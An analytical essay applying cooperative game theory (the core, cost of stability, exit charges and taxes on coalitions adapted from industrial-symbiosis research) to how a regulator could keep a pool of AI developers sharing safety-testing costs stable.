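With six developers, the core is non-empty only if each agreement costs at most a fifteenth as much as the testing programme, which is $2 million here. If an agreement costs between $2 million and $3.3 million, the full pool still saves the most money, but the core is empty and the pool can't hold together without outside help. Above $3.3 million, the developers would save more in two groups of three than in one pool.

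These limits depend on the agreements being pairwise. With a central evaluator, a larger pool can be more stable than a smaller one. Suppose every member signs one agreement with the evaluator for $12 million. With three developers, the core is still empty, because the pool still needs three agreements and any two members could do better by leaving and dealing directly with each other. The evaluator would have to cut its price to $11 million to keep all three. With six developers, the full pool saves $78 million, or $13 million per head. A group of five using the evaluator saves $12 million per head, and a pair dealing directly saves $9 million per head. No smaller group saves more per head than the full pool, so the core is non-empty.

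The burden of cooperating probably lies between these two patterns. *Coalitional Control* (2025), which is about engineering systems, describes a coordination burden that grows with the number of members and a loss of privacy that depends on who shares with whom. Even with a central evaluator, six companies may argue over every change in method.

### Scarce evaluators

A shortage of evaluators can empty the core even when agreements cost nothing. *Queueing games with an endogenous number of machines* (Atay and Trudeau, 2022) studies a group whose members each have one job to run on an expensive machine. They can buy more machines or wait in line, and waiting is costly. Developers sharing evaluation teams would face much the same choice.

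Suppose a testing team costs $10 million to set up and tests one model a month, and each developer loses $4 million for every month until its own test is finished. A developer with its own team pays $14 million. Two developers who share a team pay $10 million to set it up and lose $4 million and $8 million by waiting. Their total is $22 million instead of $28 million, so they save $3 million per developer. Three developers who share a team pay $34 million instead of $42 million, so they save less than $2.7 million per developer. The core is empty because the third developer's longer wait lowers the average saving, so however the three split it, some pair would save more by leaving to share its own team.

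With these waiting costs, the core is empty whenever a team costs more than $4 million and less than $12 million. If teams are cheaper than that, every developer hires its own and there are no savings to divide. If they are more expensive, even a pair struggles to pay for one and wants a third developer to share the bill. Atay and Trudeau prove in general that the core is non-empty when machines are cheap enough or expensive enough. At prices in between, it can switch back and forth between empty and non-empty. A regulator therefore can't assume that lowering the price of evaluators, for example by training more of them, would make a pool more stable.

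Scarcity alone doesn't make the core empty. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik showed that a market always has a non-empty core if the traders have continuous, concave utility functions, which means roughly that small changes in quantity have small effects and each extra unit is worth no more than the last. *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* (2026) similarly distinguishes linear problems with divisible quantities, where the core is never empty, from problems with all-or-nothing choices, where it can be empty.

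If each developer brought some evaluators and the work divided perfectly, the full pool could carry out half of each pair's plan. This would use every developer's evaluators exactly once and save as much as the half-and-half timetable, so the pool would pass the Bondareva–Shapley test. But a team that costs $10 million to set up can't be split this way, and neither can a laboratory or a legal agreement. Renting evaluators by the day would help more than having each group set up its own team, if a few days of their time were useful.

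### Members of unequal value

The core can also be empty because one developer adds too little to the savings. Suppose A and B each need the $30 million programme, but C makes a narrower model and needs only $10 million worth of the same tests. Each agreement between two developers costs $6 million. If C were full-sized, the core would be non-empty, because $6 million is below the $10 million limit for an agreement. But A and B save $24 million as a pair, while all three save only $22 million, because C adds $10 million in savings and requires two new agreements costing $12 million. This game fails the separate-groups check, so a regulator who wants C in the pool for safety reasons has to accept that its membership costs $2 million more than it saves.

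A very valuable member can also make the core empty. Suppose there are four developers, A, B, C and D, and A has by far the best tests. A and any one of the others can save $24 million together. B, C and D can also save $24 million together, but any two of them can save only $10 million. Any group of three that includes A can save $30 million, and all four can save $36 million. The best split into separate groups pairs A with one developer and the other two with each other, which saves only $34 million.

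To test this game we need uneven weights. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2023), in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, give the right set as one of their examples: ⅓ for each pair that includes A, and ⅔ for B, C and D together. Each developer's weights add up to 1, and the timetable is worth

⅓ × 24 + ⅓ × 24 + ⅓ × 24 + ⅔ × 24 = 40

The core is empty because the pool can't afford to satisfy every smaller group. The cheapest way to do so is to give A $16 million and the others $8 million each, which also adds up to $40 million. The pool would have to satisfy both A and the other three, because A can play them against one another and they can threaten to manage without A.

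If B, C and D could save nothing without A, the core would not be empty. It would include the division that gives A the entire $36 million, because no group could do better by leaving. So inequality among the developers doesn't always make a pool less stable. The effect depends on how much the weaker members can save without the strongest one.

### How much work the test takes

The number of coalitions roughly doubles with each new developer. Five developers can form 31 coalitions, counting single developers and the full pool, and ten can form 1,023. For ten developers, an ordinary computer can solve the linear programme, which has ten unknown shares and 1,022 inequalities, almost immediately. Garcia-Segador and colleagues address the harder problem of finding the game with a non-empty core that is closest to a given game, and their algorithm takes a few seconds for 20 players.

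Checking the balancing weights one set at a time would be a much worse method. There are infinitely many sets, but it is enough to check the minimal balanced collections, which are the ones that stop being balanced if you remove any coalition. *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* (Bludov and Zuev, 2025) proves that the number of minimal balanced collections for n players is close to 2^(n² − n + 1)/n! when n is large. For ten developers the formula gives about 7 × 10²⁰, though it is only a rough guide for so small a group. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues generated the complete list for up to seven players. The list depends only on the number of players, so a regulator with seven developers or fewer could reuse it each time it changed an estimate.

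For a pool of five to ten frontier developers, then, computing power isn't a constraint. Estimating the surpluses is much harder, since ten developers can form 1,013 groups of two or more. The regulator would have to rely on a formula with a few inputs, such as f and k, and adjust it for groups it has reason to think are unusual.

To allow for the ranges in its estimates, the regulator should run the programme twice. The first run should use the highest plausible surplus for every smaller group and the lowest for the full pool. If the core is non-empty even then, the pool has a stable division without help. The second run should use the lowest surplus for the smaller groups and the highest for the full pool. If the core is still empty, it is empty throughout the range of estimates. Suppose that the estimates of $18 million for each pair and $24 million for the full pool could each be wrong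 by 10% in either direction. In the first run, the pool would need $29.7 million to satisfy the pairs and would have $21.6 million. In the second, it would need $24.3 million and would have $26.4 million. The core would be empty in the first run but not in the second, so the regulator could not tell whether it was empty even with estimates this accurate.

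## Taxing every smaller group: the rule designed for industrial symbiosis

When the core is empty, the regulator has to change what the developers get by leaving or by staying. Yazdanpanah and colleagues designed a rule that does this for factories. It taxes away everything that any group smaller than the full one saves, so no group gains by leaving. *Industrial Symbiotic Networks as Coordinated Games* (Yazdanpanah, Yazan and Zijm, 2018) outlined the approach in three pages, and their 2020 paper added the algorithms, a worked example and the proofs.

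### From two factories to three

Two factories can always find a stable way to share their savings. Yazdanpanah and Yazan (2017), in *Industrial Symbiotic Relations as Cooperative Games*, give the example of a glass manufacturer that pays 7 units to get rid of glass powder and a ceramics manufacturer that pays 11 for a raw material. The ceramics firm could use the powder instead if the two firms spent 15 on recycling it, transporting it and managing the deal. Together they would save 3 units. Neither firm will pay more than it pays now, so the glass firm must pay between 4 and 7 and the ceramics firm between 8 and 11. Any division of the 15 within those limits is stable. The Shapley value is the midpoint, where the glass firm pays 5.5, the ceramics firm pays 9.5, and each saves 1.5.

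With three factories, pairs can threaten to leave. *Multiagent Industrial Symbiosis Systems* (Yazdanpanah, 2019) describes a ring in which one firm's excess steam drives a second firm's turbines, the second firm's waste water cools the third firm's plant, and the third firm's sludge replaces one of the first firm's raw materials. The 2020 paper's three-firm example uses the same kind of ring and has an empty core. Firms i and k can save 5 units together, i and j can save 4, j and k can save 4, and all three can save 6.

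The paper also contains a proof that two firms can always divide their savings in a way that is both stable and fair, with the Shapley value as the standard of fairness. One step relies on the false claim that the Shapley value lies in the core of every balanced game. The theorem cited for this claim, from Lloyd Shapley's 1971 article on the cores of convex games, applies only to convex games. The conclusion is still correct because every two-firm game is convex. Yazdanpanah and Yazan had stated the two-firm result correctly in their earlier paper and added that it isn't true of games in general.

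A regulator who relied on the general claim could propose an unstable division. Suppose that i, j and k together saved 6.5 instead of 6. The game would then be balanced, because the pairs' total of 13 is exactly twice 6.5. The only stable division would give 2.5 each to i and k and 1.5 to j. The Shapley value would give i and k a total of about 4.67, but they could get 5 by leaving together.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a game has to be convex to be stable. Heukers (2019), in *Investigating the Dynamics of Coalition Forming in Industrial Symbiosis Systems*, a master's thesis that Yazan and Yazdanpanah supervised, gives an example in which the three pairs of firms save 2, 3 and 1, and all three firms together save 4. Heukers concludes that the strongest pair would leave because it saves more per head than the full group. But the Shapley value gives that pair about 3.17, more than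 the 3 it could get by leaving. Heukers's remedy for unstable groups is to find the split that saves the most in total. That can't help in a superadditive game like the one with i, j and k, because no split saves more than the full group.

### Writing the game as a list of rules

The 2020 paper writes its games in a notation called marginal contribution nets, or MC-nets, which the computer scientists Samuel Ieong and Yoav Shoham introduced in 2005. Each rule in the list names some firms that have to be present, some that have to be absent, and an amount. A coalition's surplus is the sum of the amounts from every rule whose conditions it meets. The three-factory game has four rules:

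(ij, k) → 4
(ik, j) → 5
(jk, i) → 4
(ijk, ∅) → 6

A rule applies when the firms before the comma are present and the firms after it are absent. ∅ means no firm has to be absent. The coalition of i and j meets only the first rule's conditions, so its surplus is 4. If the first three rules didn't exclude the third firm, the full group would meet the conditions of all four and would seem to save 19.

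Taxes and subsidies can take the same form, so a regulator can add them to the list. If ι(S) is the payment to coalition S, with a minus sign for a tax, the coalition ends up with

c(S) = v(S) + ι(S)

Yazdanpanah and colleagues call the result a coordinated game.

MC-nets can be much shorter than a full list of coalitions. *Transaction Cost Allocation in Industrial Symbiosis* (Yazdanpanah, Yazan and Zijm, 2020) studies a cluster of six firms with seven exchanges between pairs of them. Seven rules would describe that game, one for each exchange, but the paper uses a separate rule for each of the 57 possible groups of two or more firms. With this approach, a pool of ten developers would need 1,013 rules, each with its own estimated surplus. Yazdanpanah, Yazan and Zijm acknowledge that "we lack methods for defining the value of each and every coalition."

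### Promoted, permitted and prohibited groups

Before setting any taxes, the regulator labels every possible group as promoted, permitted or prohibited. The labels reflect public policy and don't depend on how much a group saves, so the regulator could prohibit even a very profitable exchange of hazardous waste. In the three-factory example, the regulator promotes the full group because it produces no waste and prohibits all the smaller groups because they would discharge hazardous waste.

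This reasoning doesn't carry over well to AI testing. Two factories that leave the ring cause pollution, but two developers that leave a testing pool and keep sharing tests with each other do no harm by sharing. They may well test more thoroughly than developers that share nothing. A regulator might therefore want to label the pair permitted, and Yazdanpanah and colleagues intend permitted groups to pay no tax. But their algorithm taxes every group that isn't promoted, so a permitted pair would pay as much as a prohibited one.

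### How the algorithm sets the taxes

The algorithm goes through the rules one at a time. If the full group meets a rule's conditions, the tax is zero. Otherwise, the tax equals the amount in the rule. For the three factories, this produces taxes of 4, 5 and 4 on the three pairs and no tax on the full group. For developers A, B and C, it works out as follows.

| Developers testing together | Surplus ($ million) | Tax ($ million) | Left after tax ($ million) |
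|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Three | 24 | 0 | 24 |

No pair can now get anything by leaving, so the equal split of $8 million each is stable. Before the tax, that split gave each pair $2 million less than it could get by leaving.

The algorithm only works if the list has a separate rule for each group. We could also describe the three-factory game with these four rules:

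(ij, ∅) → 4
(ik, ∅) → 5
(jk, ∅) → 4
(ijk, ∅) → −7

Every coalition has the same surplus as before, including the full group, which still saves 4 + 5 + 4 − 7 = 6. But the full group now meets the conditions of all four rules, so the algorithm sets every tax to zero and the core stays empty. A regulator therefore can't use the shorter lists that make MC-nets attractive unless the algorithm first expands them.

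Yazdanpanah and colleagues assume that the game is superadditive. Even without this assumption, the taxes would hold the full group together as long as it saved something, so a regulator could end up preserving a wasteful pool. In the earlier example where C made a narrower model, A and B saved $24 million as a pair, but all three developers together saved only $22 million. A $24 million tax on the pair would keep the three together at a cost of $2 million a year in lost savings. The regulator might accept that cost for safety, but should know about it first.

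The rule is also hard to reconcile with the standards Yazdanpanah and colleagues set for it. They want firms to keep their freedom in the market, and say no firm or group should have to accept less than it could get elsewhere. They criticize an earlier scheme for sharing water between factories because it expected one company to bear extra costs. But under their own rule, if the full group used the Shapley value, i and k would together get about 4.33, while without the tax they could have got 5 by leaving. Staying is rational only because the regulator has made leaving worse. A subsidy wouldn't have this drawback, though someone outside the pool would have to pay for it.

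### Larger taxes than necessary

The taxes are far higher than they need to be. The three pairs of factories can save 13 in total, and the core is non-empty if that figure is no more than 12. A tax of ⅓ on each pair would therefore be enough, but the algorithm sets taxes of 4, 5 and 4. Yazdanpanah and colleagues also mention a subsidy of 10 for the full group. The group already saves 6 and needs 6.5 to satisfy every pair, so 0.5 would be enough. They offer the 10 only as an illustration and don't look for the smallest subsidy that works, which a regulator can find with linear programming.

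A high tax gives the regulator plenty of room for error, and nobody pays it if everyone stays in the pool. For A, B and C, a tax of $2 million on each pair would be just enough to hold the pool together. Suppose the regulator instead taxes each pair's entire estimated surplus. The true surplus is $18 million, but the pool will hold together with any estimate of at least $2 million, including an overestimate. The algorithm as written requires the regulator to know every group's surplus, but for stability the regulator only has to avoid setting the taxes too low. A flat tax of $20 million on any pair would work just as well in this example.

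The algorithm's taxes protect the full pool by taking all the savings from every smaller pool, including those a regulator would want if the full pool broke up for some other reason. Suppose A falls out with the others and goes back to testing alone. A pays nothing, because a developer that tests alone has no surplus to tax. This exemption becomes a serious weakness once we allow for competition between developers. B and C could still save $18 million by sharing tests, but the tax would take all of it, so they might as well test separately too. A $2 million tax would leave them $16 million and a good reason to keep cooperating.

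The regulator also has to find out who is cooperating and collect the tax. Yazdanpanah and colleagues assume that the regulator controls an account for each firm and can always collect what the firm owes. Cooperation would be harder to detect between AI developers than between factories, because developers can exchange test questions by email, while factories that exchange waste need trucks or pipes.

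### Who gets the savings

The taxes don't determine how the members should divide their savings. When no smaller group can get anything by leaving, every division is stable as long as nobody's share is negative. A could take the whole $24 million and leave B and C with nothing, and B and C still couldn't do better as a pair. Before the tax, a developer with a poor offer could threaten to leave with a partner. The tax removes that threat, and the members have to agree on a division by bargaining or let the regulator decide.

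The Shapley value is an obvious way to divide the savings, but the regulator has to decide whether to calculate it before or after the taxes. Before the taxes, it gives i and k about 2.17 each and j about 1.67, because the pair without j saves the most. After the taxes, every pair is worth nothing, so the three firms are interchangeable and each gets 2. Both divisions are stable under the rule. Yazdanpanah and colleagues use the pre-tax surpluses to divide tax refunds, which suggests that they would divide the savings the same way, but the algorithm that sets the taxes doesn't require it.

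The choice would matter a great deal to a developer with unusually good tests, such as A in the earlier example, where four developers save $36 million together. The Shapley value before the taxes gives A $14 million and the others about $7.3 million each. After the taxes, it gives each of the four $9 million. A would have good reason to oppose a rule that took away its bargaining power without guaranteeing it the $14 million.

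### Promoting more than one group

A regulator may want to promote several groups at once. Yazdanpanah and colleagues warn that taxes designed to protect one group can ruin another, so they require that each firm belong to at most one promoted group. This rules out promoting both a group and a smaller group within it.

This condition would be awkward to apply to AI developers, whose arrangements already overlap. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and they are also planning a standards body of their own. A regulator who followed the condition couldn't promote both. The regulator could instead treat different kinds of cooperation as separate games, such as one for sharing information and another for running tests. It would then have to tax activities instead of groups, and be sure that the savings from one activity didn't depend on the other.

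The condition is also stricter than stability requires. Suppose the regulator promotes the full pool of A, B and C but also exempts the pair of A and B from tax. If A and B get $9 million each and C gets $6 million, A and B together receive the full $18 million that they could save alone, and the other two pairs, which are still taxed, can't gain by leaving. The full pool is stable even though the two promoted groups overlap. A regulator could therefore let one pair of developers continue an existing exchange without endangering the pool, if the pool's members agreed on a suitable division. Exempting all three pairs would make the core empty again.

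The paper's text allows each firm to belong to at most one promoted group, but the formula in its main theorem requires only that no firm belong to all the promoted groups at once. The three pairs of factories satisfy the formula because no factory is in all three, even though each is in two. A regulator should follow the stricter condition in the text.

The paper's procedure also poses a practical difficulty because it runs the algorithm separately for each promoted group and then combines the resulting taxes. If each run covers only the members of one group, developers from different pools can team up and pay no tax. But if each run covers every developer, the run for one promoted group taxes the other promoted groups. The regulator can avoid both problems by drawing up a single list of taxes that covers every group without a promoted label.

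### Giving the tax back

Yazdanpanah and colleagues want the rule to balance its budget, so that the regulator pays out whatever it collects. They describe this as a "Robin-Hood" principle. Their second algorithm first checks which groups have actually formed. It then gives the tax revenue to the firms in promoted groups that held together, in proportion to their Shapley values. If τ is the tax collected and R is the set of all the firms that qualify, firm i receives

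τ × φ(i) / v(R)

where φ(i) is its Shapley value in the game among the firms in R.

Suppose there are six developers and the regulator promotes two pools, one with A, B and C and one with D, E and F. Each pool has the same savings as in our running example. D and E leave F, save $18 million as a pair and pay it all in tax. A, B and C stayed together, so they share the $18 million and get $6 million each. F gets nothing because its pool no longer exists, even though F never left.

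When the full pool is the only promoted group, no developer ever receives a refund. If every developer stays, there is no tax to share. If A and B leave, the regulator collects $18 million, but the promoted group has failed and no developer qualifies for a refund, so R is empty and the formula divides by zero. The budget balances only when no tax is collected, so a regulator can't count on the tax to fund a subsidy for the pool.

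Refunds can also weaken the deterrent. In the six-developer example, D and E would together get $16 million under an equal split of their pool's savings. If they break away, they keep nothing after tax, but A, B and C receive $18 million in refunds. A, B and C could secretly promise D and E $17 million of it. Each side would gain $1 million, and F would lose $8 million. Yazdanpanah and colleagues recognize part of the danger and calculate refunds only after the groups have formed, because paying them earlier could encourage firms to leave promoted groups. But developers who know the formula can work out their refunds in advance. The regulator could avoid the problem by keeping the revenue or spending it on something no developer controls, such as independent safety research.

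### The search for a real test

Yazdanpanah and colleagues left realistic case studies and simulations of the rule to future work, and no test of it on real firms seems to have appeared since. *A Multiagent Framework for Coordinating Industrial Symbiotic Networks*, a shorter version that Yazdanpanah, Yazan and Zijm presented at a workshop in September 2020, uses the same invented example. Yazdanpanah reports in his thesis that sessions with industrial firms helped validate its methods, but the chapter on this rule has no case study, unlike the chapters on evaluating exchanges and sharing transaction costs. The waste-heat case in Heukers is hypothetical.

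*Learning strategic cooperative behavior in industrial symbiosis* (Yazan, Yazdanpanah and Fraccascia, 2020), a related study from the same group, simulated companies that repeatedly negotiate over the costs of exchanging waste. An opportunistic company could gain more in the short term, but the simulated companies learned that sharing costs fairly paid off in the long run. This gives some reason to think that repeated dealings can encourage cooperation without a tax, though the study doesn't examine whether a group with an empty core would hold together.

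The six-firm cluster comes closest to a real case. Yazdanpanah and colleagues adapted it from a working industrial network, omitting the companies' names and changing some of the figures for confidentiality. Its seven exchanges save 34 units in all, and one firm takes part in five of them. The paper proposes dividing the cost of a shared information system according to each firm's savings and position in the network. The best-connected firm would pay about 33% of the cost, and the smallest contributor about 10%.

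A coalition's savings in this cluster are the sum of the savings from exchanges between its members. Another firm can add exchanges but never makes the existing ones more expensive, so the game is convex and the core can't be empty. The factories could therefore divide their savings stably without any tax. To test the tax rule, researchers would need firms whose cooperation becomes more costly as the group grows, as it does for A, B and C.

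## Calculating the smallest subsidy or exit charge that works

The rule designed for factories would take all $18 million from any pair of developers that left the pool, although a tax of $2 million would be enough to keep them in. A regulator who wants to interfere as little as possible has to find the smallest change that makes the core non-empty. Some change is necessary because, when the core is empty, the members who gain most from the pool cannot pay the others enough to keep every group from leaving.

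### Why side payments can't fill an empty core

Suppose A gets $12 million of the pool's savings and B and C get $6 million each. B and C have $12 million between them but could save $18 million by leaving together. If A pays each of them $2 million to stay, all three have $8 million, and every pair has $2 million less than it could save by leaving.

Any other side payment would fail too, because it would only change how the pool divides the $24 million. An empty core means that under every possible division, some coalition would gain by leaving.

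Side payments do help when a stable division exists but the members haven't found it. In the earlier example, where A and B could save $26 million as a pair and all three could save $30 million, an equal split would lead A and B to leave. If C paid each of them $3 million out of its $10 million share, nobody would have a reason to leave.

When the core is empty, the pool can stay together only if someone outside it adds money, the regulator makes leaving less attractive, or the cost of testing together changes.

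### The smallest subsidy

Suppose a regulator offers the developers a subsidy of Δ if they all stay in the pool, and lets them divide it however they like. The full pool's surplus rises to v(N) + Δ, and every smaller coalition's surplus stays the same. Bachrach and colleagues define the cost of stability as the smallest Δ ≥ 0 that makes the core non-empty.

The linear programme that we used to test the core also gives the smallest subsidy that works when the core is empty. This subsidy, called the cost of stability, is the smallest total that would satisfy every smaller coalition, minus v(N). For A, B and C, it is 27 − 24, or $3 million a year. Each developer then gets $9 million, and each pair gets the $18 million that it could save alone. No other division of the $27 million is stable, so the developers would have to agree on this one. A regulator might pay a little more to give them room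 to bargain. With a subsidy of $4.5 million, one developer's share could be anywhere from $7.5 million to $10.5 million.

Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2018), in *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game*, give an example of three hospitals that need an X-ray machine. A $5 million machine can serve two hospitals, and a $9 million machine can serve all three. However they split the $9 million, some pair pays at least $6 million and would rather buy the smaller machine. The mayor solves the problem by contributing $3 million, but $1.5 million would be enough. Each hospital would then pay $2.5 million, so no pair would save money by leaving to buy the $5 million machine.

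The hospitals are dividing a bill, while our developers are dividing savings. The 2018 paper proves that the smallest subsidy is the same amount either way, which is why the pool's bill was also $3 million more than it could charge its members. A regulator should state the subsidy in dollars, because it is 12.5% of the pool's savings but less than 5% of its bill.

The subsidy is good value in this example. If a pair breaks away, $6 million of savings is lost every year, and the regulator can prevent that by paying $3 million. But a subsidy can also preserve a pool that wastes money. Qi's *Cooperative Game Models for Scheduling Problems* describes four jobs that would cost 60 in total if each had its own machine and 115 if all four shared one. The smallest subsidy that keeps them together is 55, which equals the extra cost of sharing a machine.

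In the earlier case where C made a narrower model, the smallest subsidy is $2 million, and all of it pays for waste.

### How large the subsidy could be

A regulator may want to know the worst case before estimating any surpluses. For superadditive games with n players, Bachrach and colleagues proved in 2009 that the subsidy never has to exceed

(√n − 1) × v(N)

The proof treats the balancing weights from the Bondareva–Shapley test as a timetable that divides each member's year among groups. The members need as much money in total as the most valuable timetable is worth. Because the game is superadditive, two groups with no member in common can merge without losing any savings, so we can assume that every two groups overlap. Let m be the size of the smallest group. Every group includes at least one of those m members, and each member has only one year to divide, so the weights add up to at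 most m. They also add up to at most n/m, because the members have n years between them and each unit of weight uses at least m of those years. Either m or n/m is at most √n, so the weights add up to at most √n. Since no group saves more than the full pool, the timetable is worth at most √n × v(N). The pool itself provides v(N), so the subsidy needs to be at most (√n − 1) × v(N).

Some games come close to this limit. Bachrach and colleagues build them from finite projective planes, which are sets of points and lines in which every two lines meet at one point. The smallest has seven points and seven lines, which can represent seven developers and seven particular trios. Every developer belongs to three trios, and every two trios share a member. Each of these trios can save $24 million, the full pool can save no more than that, and a group that doesn't contain one of the trios saves nothing.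 Each trio must get at least $24 million to stay, which takes $8 million per developer, or $56 million in all. The pool saves only $24 million, so the regulator would have to pay the other $32 million.

The limit is lower for interchangeable developers, but the two papers give different figures. The 2009 theorem says that the subsidy is at most twice v(N). Its proof, however, gives the members a total of twice v(N), and half of that is the pool's own savings, so the subsidy is at most v(N). The 2018 version corrects this and sharpens the result. The members never need more than (2 − 2/(n + 1)) × v(N) in total, which puts the subsidy at no more than

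(n − 1)/(n + 1) × v(N)

For three developers, this is half of the surplus, or $12 million in our example. For ten, it is about 82%, compared with a general limit of 216%.

Our assumed costs for a testing pool lead to much smaller subsidies. For example, suppose six developers share a $30 million programme and pay $3.2 million for each pairwise agreement. The full pool saves $102 million, or $17 million per developer. Groups of five save $17.6 million per developer, and groups of four save the most, at $17.7 million. Matching that for all six developers takes 6 × 17.7, or $106.2 million, so the subsidy is $4.2 million. That is about 4% of the surplus, compared with a limit of 71% for six interchangeable developers.

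### The smallest exit charge

Instead of paying developers to stay, the regulator can charge them for leaving. Suppose any coalition that leaves has to pay z, whatever its size. A division is then stable if

x(S) ≥ v(S) − z for every coalition S smaller than the full pool

The set of divisions that meet this condition for the smallest possible z is called the least core. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced this way of relaxing the core in the 1960s. For A, B and C, adding the three pairs' conditions gives 2 × 24 ≥ 3 × (18 − z), so z must be at least 2. With a charge of $2 million, any pair that leaves keeps $16 million, which is what two developers get in the pool under the equal split.

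The regulator could also charge each developer that leaves. In this example the smallest charge that works is $1 million per developer, so a pair leaving together would again pay $2 million. Zou and colleagues show that the smallest total subsidy always equals the number of players times the smallest charge per player. Charging a developer $1 million for leaving has the same effect on its decision as paying it $1 million to stay. But the regulator has to pay the subsidy to all three developers every year, while nobody ever pays the charge if it works.

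Bachrach and colleagues showed in 2018 that when the charge falls on a whole coalition, the subsidy in a superadditive game with n players and an empty core is at least n/(n − 1) times the charge and at most √n times. With three players, the subsidy is always one and a half times the charge, because the only timetable that matters gives half the year to each pair. The hospitals, for example, need a subsidy of $1.5 million or a charge of $1 million.

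An exit charge could also be a share of a pair's savings. A tax of one-ninth would take the same $2 million from the $18 million. A pair that believed there was a one-in-nine chance of the authorities stopping its cooperation and wiping out its savings would likewise expect to save $16 million on average. A smaller chance would be enough to deter cautious managers.

### Combining a charge with a subsidy

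A regulator may not have the power to charge $2 million or the budget to pay $3 million. Lindong Liu, Xiangtong Qi and Zhou Xu combined the two instruments in *Simultaneous penalization and subsidization for stabilizing grand cooperation* (2018). They write ω(z) for the smallest subsidy that holds the full group together when anyone who leaves has to pay a penalty of z. In our example, the pairs' demands fall from 18 to 18 − z each, so the members need 1.5 × (18 − z) in total and

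ω(z) = 1.5 × (18 − z) − 24 = 3 − 1.5z, for z between 0 and 2

| Charge on a departing pair ($ million) | Subsidy to the full pool ($ million) | Each developer's share if it stays ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 8.75 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 |

Each extra $1 million of exit charge reduces the required subsidy by $1.5 million, because the three pairs each have a balancing weight of ½, which adds up to 1.5. Qi gives a three-player example with different costs, where a charge of z requires a subsidy of 1 − 1.5z, and the slope is the same for the same reason.

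In larger games, the exchange rate between charge and subsidy can fall as the charge rises. With no charge, the six developers' pool needs a subsidy of $4.2 million to satisfy the groups of four. Each extra $1 million of charge replaces $1.5 million of subsidy until the charge reaches $2 million. A charge affects a group of four more than a group of five because fewer members share it, so above $2 million the groups of five are harder to satisfy than the groups of four. Each extra $1 million then replaces only $1.2 million of subsidy, and the subsidy reaches zero when the charge is $3 million. The rate never rises, because the subsidy must always cover the timetable that requires the largest subsidy, and a higher charge reduces that requirement most for timetables with the largest total weight.

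A small charge is useful to a regulator who faces resistance to high ones, because the first part of the charge saves the most public money and the last part saves the least.

### Charging some groups more than others

A uniform charge is simple, but it also applies to groups that have no reason to leave the pool. Among the six developers, a group of three saves $50.4 million on its own, less than the $51 million its members get under an equal split of the full pool's savings. If the full pool broke up and the regulator kept charging smaller pools, this group would still have to pay $3 million.

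Zick, Polukarov and Jennings (2013), in *Taxation and Stability in Cooperative Games*, look for the set of taxes on coalitions with the smallest total. They find that the regulator can start from a division of the full pool's savings and tax each coalition only on what it would gain by leaving:

tax on S = v(S) − x(S), or zero if S wouldn't gain

When players are interchangeable, an equal split gives the smallest total. A group of five developers would pay $3 million, a group of four would pay $2.8 million, and smaller groups would pay nothing. For A, B and C, the formula gives $2 million for each pair, the same as the uniform charge.

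This approach also lets the regulator choose which division to make stable. In the three-factory example, where the pairs can save 4, 5 and 4 and all three firms can save 6, a uniform charge of ⅓ makes only one division stable, which gives firm j about 1.33. The Shapley value would give j about 1.67. To make that division stable, the regulator would charge the strongest pair ⅔ and each of the other pairs ⅙. The charges add up to 1 in both cases.

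However, the smallest total doesn't determine which taxes to charge. The regulator could instead charge B and C $6 million for leaving together and leave the other two pairs untaxed. The total would still be $6 million, but the division 12, 6, 6 would be stable, with A getting twice as much as B or C. The total measures how much the taxes reduce what groups could get by leaving, not expected revenue, since nobody pays while the pool holds. A regulator would also have to consider which groups the taxes affect.

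### Limiting which groups can form

The regulator could go further and prohibit certain groups. Suppose B and C may share tests only if A takes part. Only two conditions remain, a + b ≥ 18 and a + c ≥ 18, and the division 12, 6, 6 satisfies both, so the core is no longer empty. The regulator has spent nothing, but every stable division now gives A at least $12 million, because A is the only developer with a choice of partners.

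The economist Roger Myerson introduced this kind of restriction in 1977. He drew the players as points in a network and allowed a group to form only if links within the group connected all its members. If the network is a tree, meaning it has no loops, a superadditive game always has a non-empty core. With B and C unlinked, our developers form a tree with A in the middle.

*Bounding the Cost of Stability in Games over Interaction Networks*, by Meir, Zick and colleagues, limits the total payment needed to keep all members in the group when their network has loops. The limit depends on the network's treewidth, which is 1 for a tree and rises as the network becomes more tangled. In a superadditive game on a network of treewidth k, the members need at most k + 1 times the full group's surplus. For a ring, in which each developer can work only with its two neighbors, the maximum falls to twice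 the surplus.

Meir and two co-authors conjectured in 2011 that the number of links per player limits the multiple of the surplus that members need. The later paper disproves this by constructing networks in which nobody has more than six links but the multiple is arbitrarily large. A rule that capped the number of rivals each developer could work with would therefore not guarantee a small subsidy, although the multiple becomes extreme only with a very large number of players. With ten developers, the √n limit still applies.

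A regulator who wanted a tree without favoring a developer could put an evaluator in the middle and let rivals share tests only through it. Nobody could then cooperate without the evaluator, so the core would be non-empty. But one of the stable divisions would give the evaluator all the savings, so the regulator would have to run the evaluator or control its prices. The regulator would also have to stop the evaluator from serving a breakaway pair.

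### Changing the prices that developers pay

Subsidies and exit charges depend on which group a developer belongs to. As an alternative, *Stabilizing Grand Cooperation via Cost Adjustment* (Liu, Qi and Xu, 2024) proposes changing the prices that every group faces. The new prices must make the core non-empty, make the regulator's preferred way of cooperating the cheapest for the full group, and keep the full group's bill within a chosen range.

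Raising a single cost can be enough to keep a group together. *Stable solutions of grand coalitions in unbalanced cooperative games* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese-language review, compares the remedies in an example with four customers and four places where a company could open a facility. The cheapest plan for the whole group costs 29, but the group can't charge its members more than 26.5 in total without driving some of them away. A subsidy of 2.5 would solve the problem, and so would a fine of 2 on any group that left. The regulator could also raise the cost of serving one customer from one facility from 1 to 100. The whole group could still be served for 29, but leaving would become more expensive for some of the smaller groups. Forbidding that facility from serving that customer would have the same effect.

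Subsidizing every agreement between developers would cost the public $6 million, twice the smallest subsidy that works. The cost of these agreements is what empties the core, and the core becomes non-empty when an agreement costs $10 million instead of $12 million. The regulator would therefore pay $2 million for each of the full pool's three agreements. The subsidy has to be this large because a pair that leaves also gets $2 million off its agreement, which makes leaving more attractive. If the regulator paid only for agreements within the full pool, $1 million for each would be enough.

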